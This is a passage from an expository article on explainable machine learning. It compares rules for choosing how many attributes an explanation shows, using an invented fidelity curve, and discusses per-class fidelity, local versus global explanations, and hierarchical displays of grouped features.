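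Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which the best balance depended on the task. People checking a model against regulations did better with faithful explanations, even complicated ones, while people answering what-if questions did better with robust ones.

### Four rules and one curve

There are several ways to choose how many attributes to show, and they can give very different answers. Suppose tests of an explanation method produce this invented curve:

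| Attributes shown | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 52% | 68% | 80% | 88% | 93% | 96% | 97% |

Here is what four kinds of rule would choose from these seven sizes:

| Rule | Setting | Attributes chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum fidelity | at least 95% | 32 |
| Minimum fidelity | at least 90% | 16 |
| Stop when gains tail off | next doubling adds less than 5 points | 16 |
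| Stop when gains tail off | each further attribute adds less than 1 point | 8 |
| Reader's limit | at most 5 attributes | 4 |
| Price per attribute | 1 point of fidelity | 8 |
| Price per attribute | 0.1 points of fidelity | 32 |

The answers range from 4 to 32, and two reasonable definitions of "tailing off" give results that differ by a factor of two. FLINT recommends a rule of this kind, and Ramaswamy and colleagues used one in ELUDE, choosing the sparsity at which the slope of the curve changed sharply. Such a rule finds the point beyond which extra attributes add too little fidelity to justify including them, but fidelity at that point may still be too low for the task. Setting a minimum fidelity prevents this but may require more attributes than a reader can follow, while a limit chosen for the reader may allow too few to represent the model faithfully.

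Setting both a minimum fidelity and a limit on the number of attributes shows when the two conflict. If an auditor needs 95% fidelity and will read only five attributes, no point on this curve meets both requirements. The options are to find better attributes, group them, or replace the model with a simpler one. Adding an unnamed remainder would raise the measured fidelity but wouldn't tell the auditor any more about why the model produced its output.

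The curve also shows only average fidelity. An overall fidelity of 88% could mean 100% on common classes and 0% on rare ones, so it is safer to set a minimum fidelity for each class than for the whole model.

### One number for everything, or more on request

Showing a fixed number of attributes is easy. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), for example, describes sparse explanations for a user study that keep only the two largest scores for each input. But a fixed number can be too many for one image and too few for another. Suppose one attribute makes up 90% of the total contributions for one image and a second makes up 5%, while ten attributes make up 10% each for another. A list of five would include three attributes that add little for the first image, and would cover only half of the contributions for the second. The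 95% rule behind NCC, the count of contributing concepts, would show two attributes for the first image and ten for the second.

This flexibility suits *local* explanations, which account for one prediction. *Global* explanations describe a model's behaviour across a whole dataset, where a shared list of attributes makes cases easier to compare. But an attribute that matters in only 1% of cases would rank low on such a list, even if it decides those cases.

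*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 methods that measure a feature's influence by removing it. Some, such as SHAP, give every feature a score, so someone still has to decide how many to show. Others, such as L2X, select a subset of the features.

A hierarchy leaves some of the choice of how many attributes to show to the reader. Nested dictionaries already put general features before specific ones, and a display can likewise show groups before their members. In the breast-cancer example, a reader could start with ten lines and open one group to see its three measurements, which makes 13 lines instead of 30. The practitioners tended to switch between groups and features, which supports this design, and their most common request was for more interactivity. However, the interviews didn't test whether switching led to better answers.

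Readers also need to know which groups to open. A merged weight of +0.5 looks unimportant, so few readers would open the group and find +3.0 and −2.5 inside. A display could mark such groups by comparing the total with the sum of the absolute values, which is 5.5 for patient A and 0.5 for patient B.
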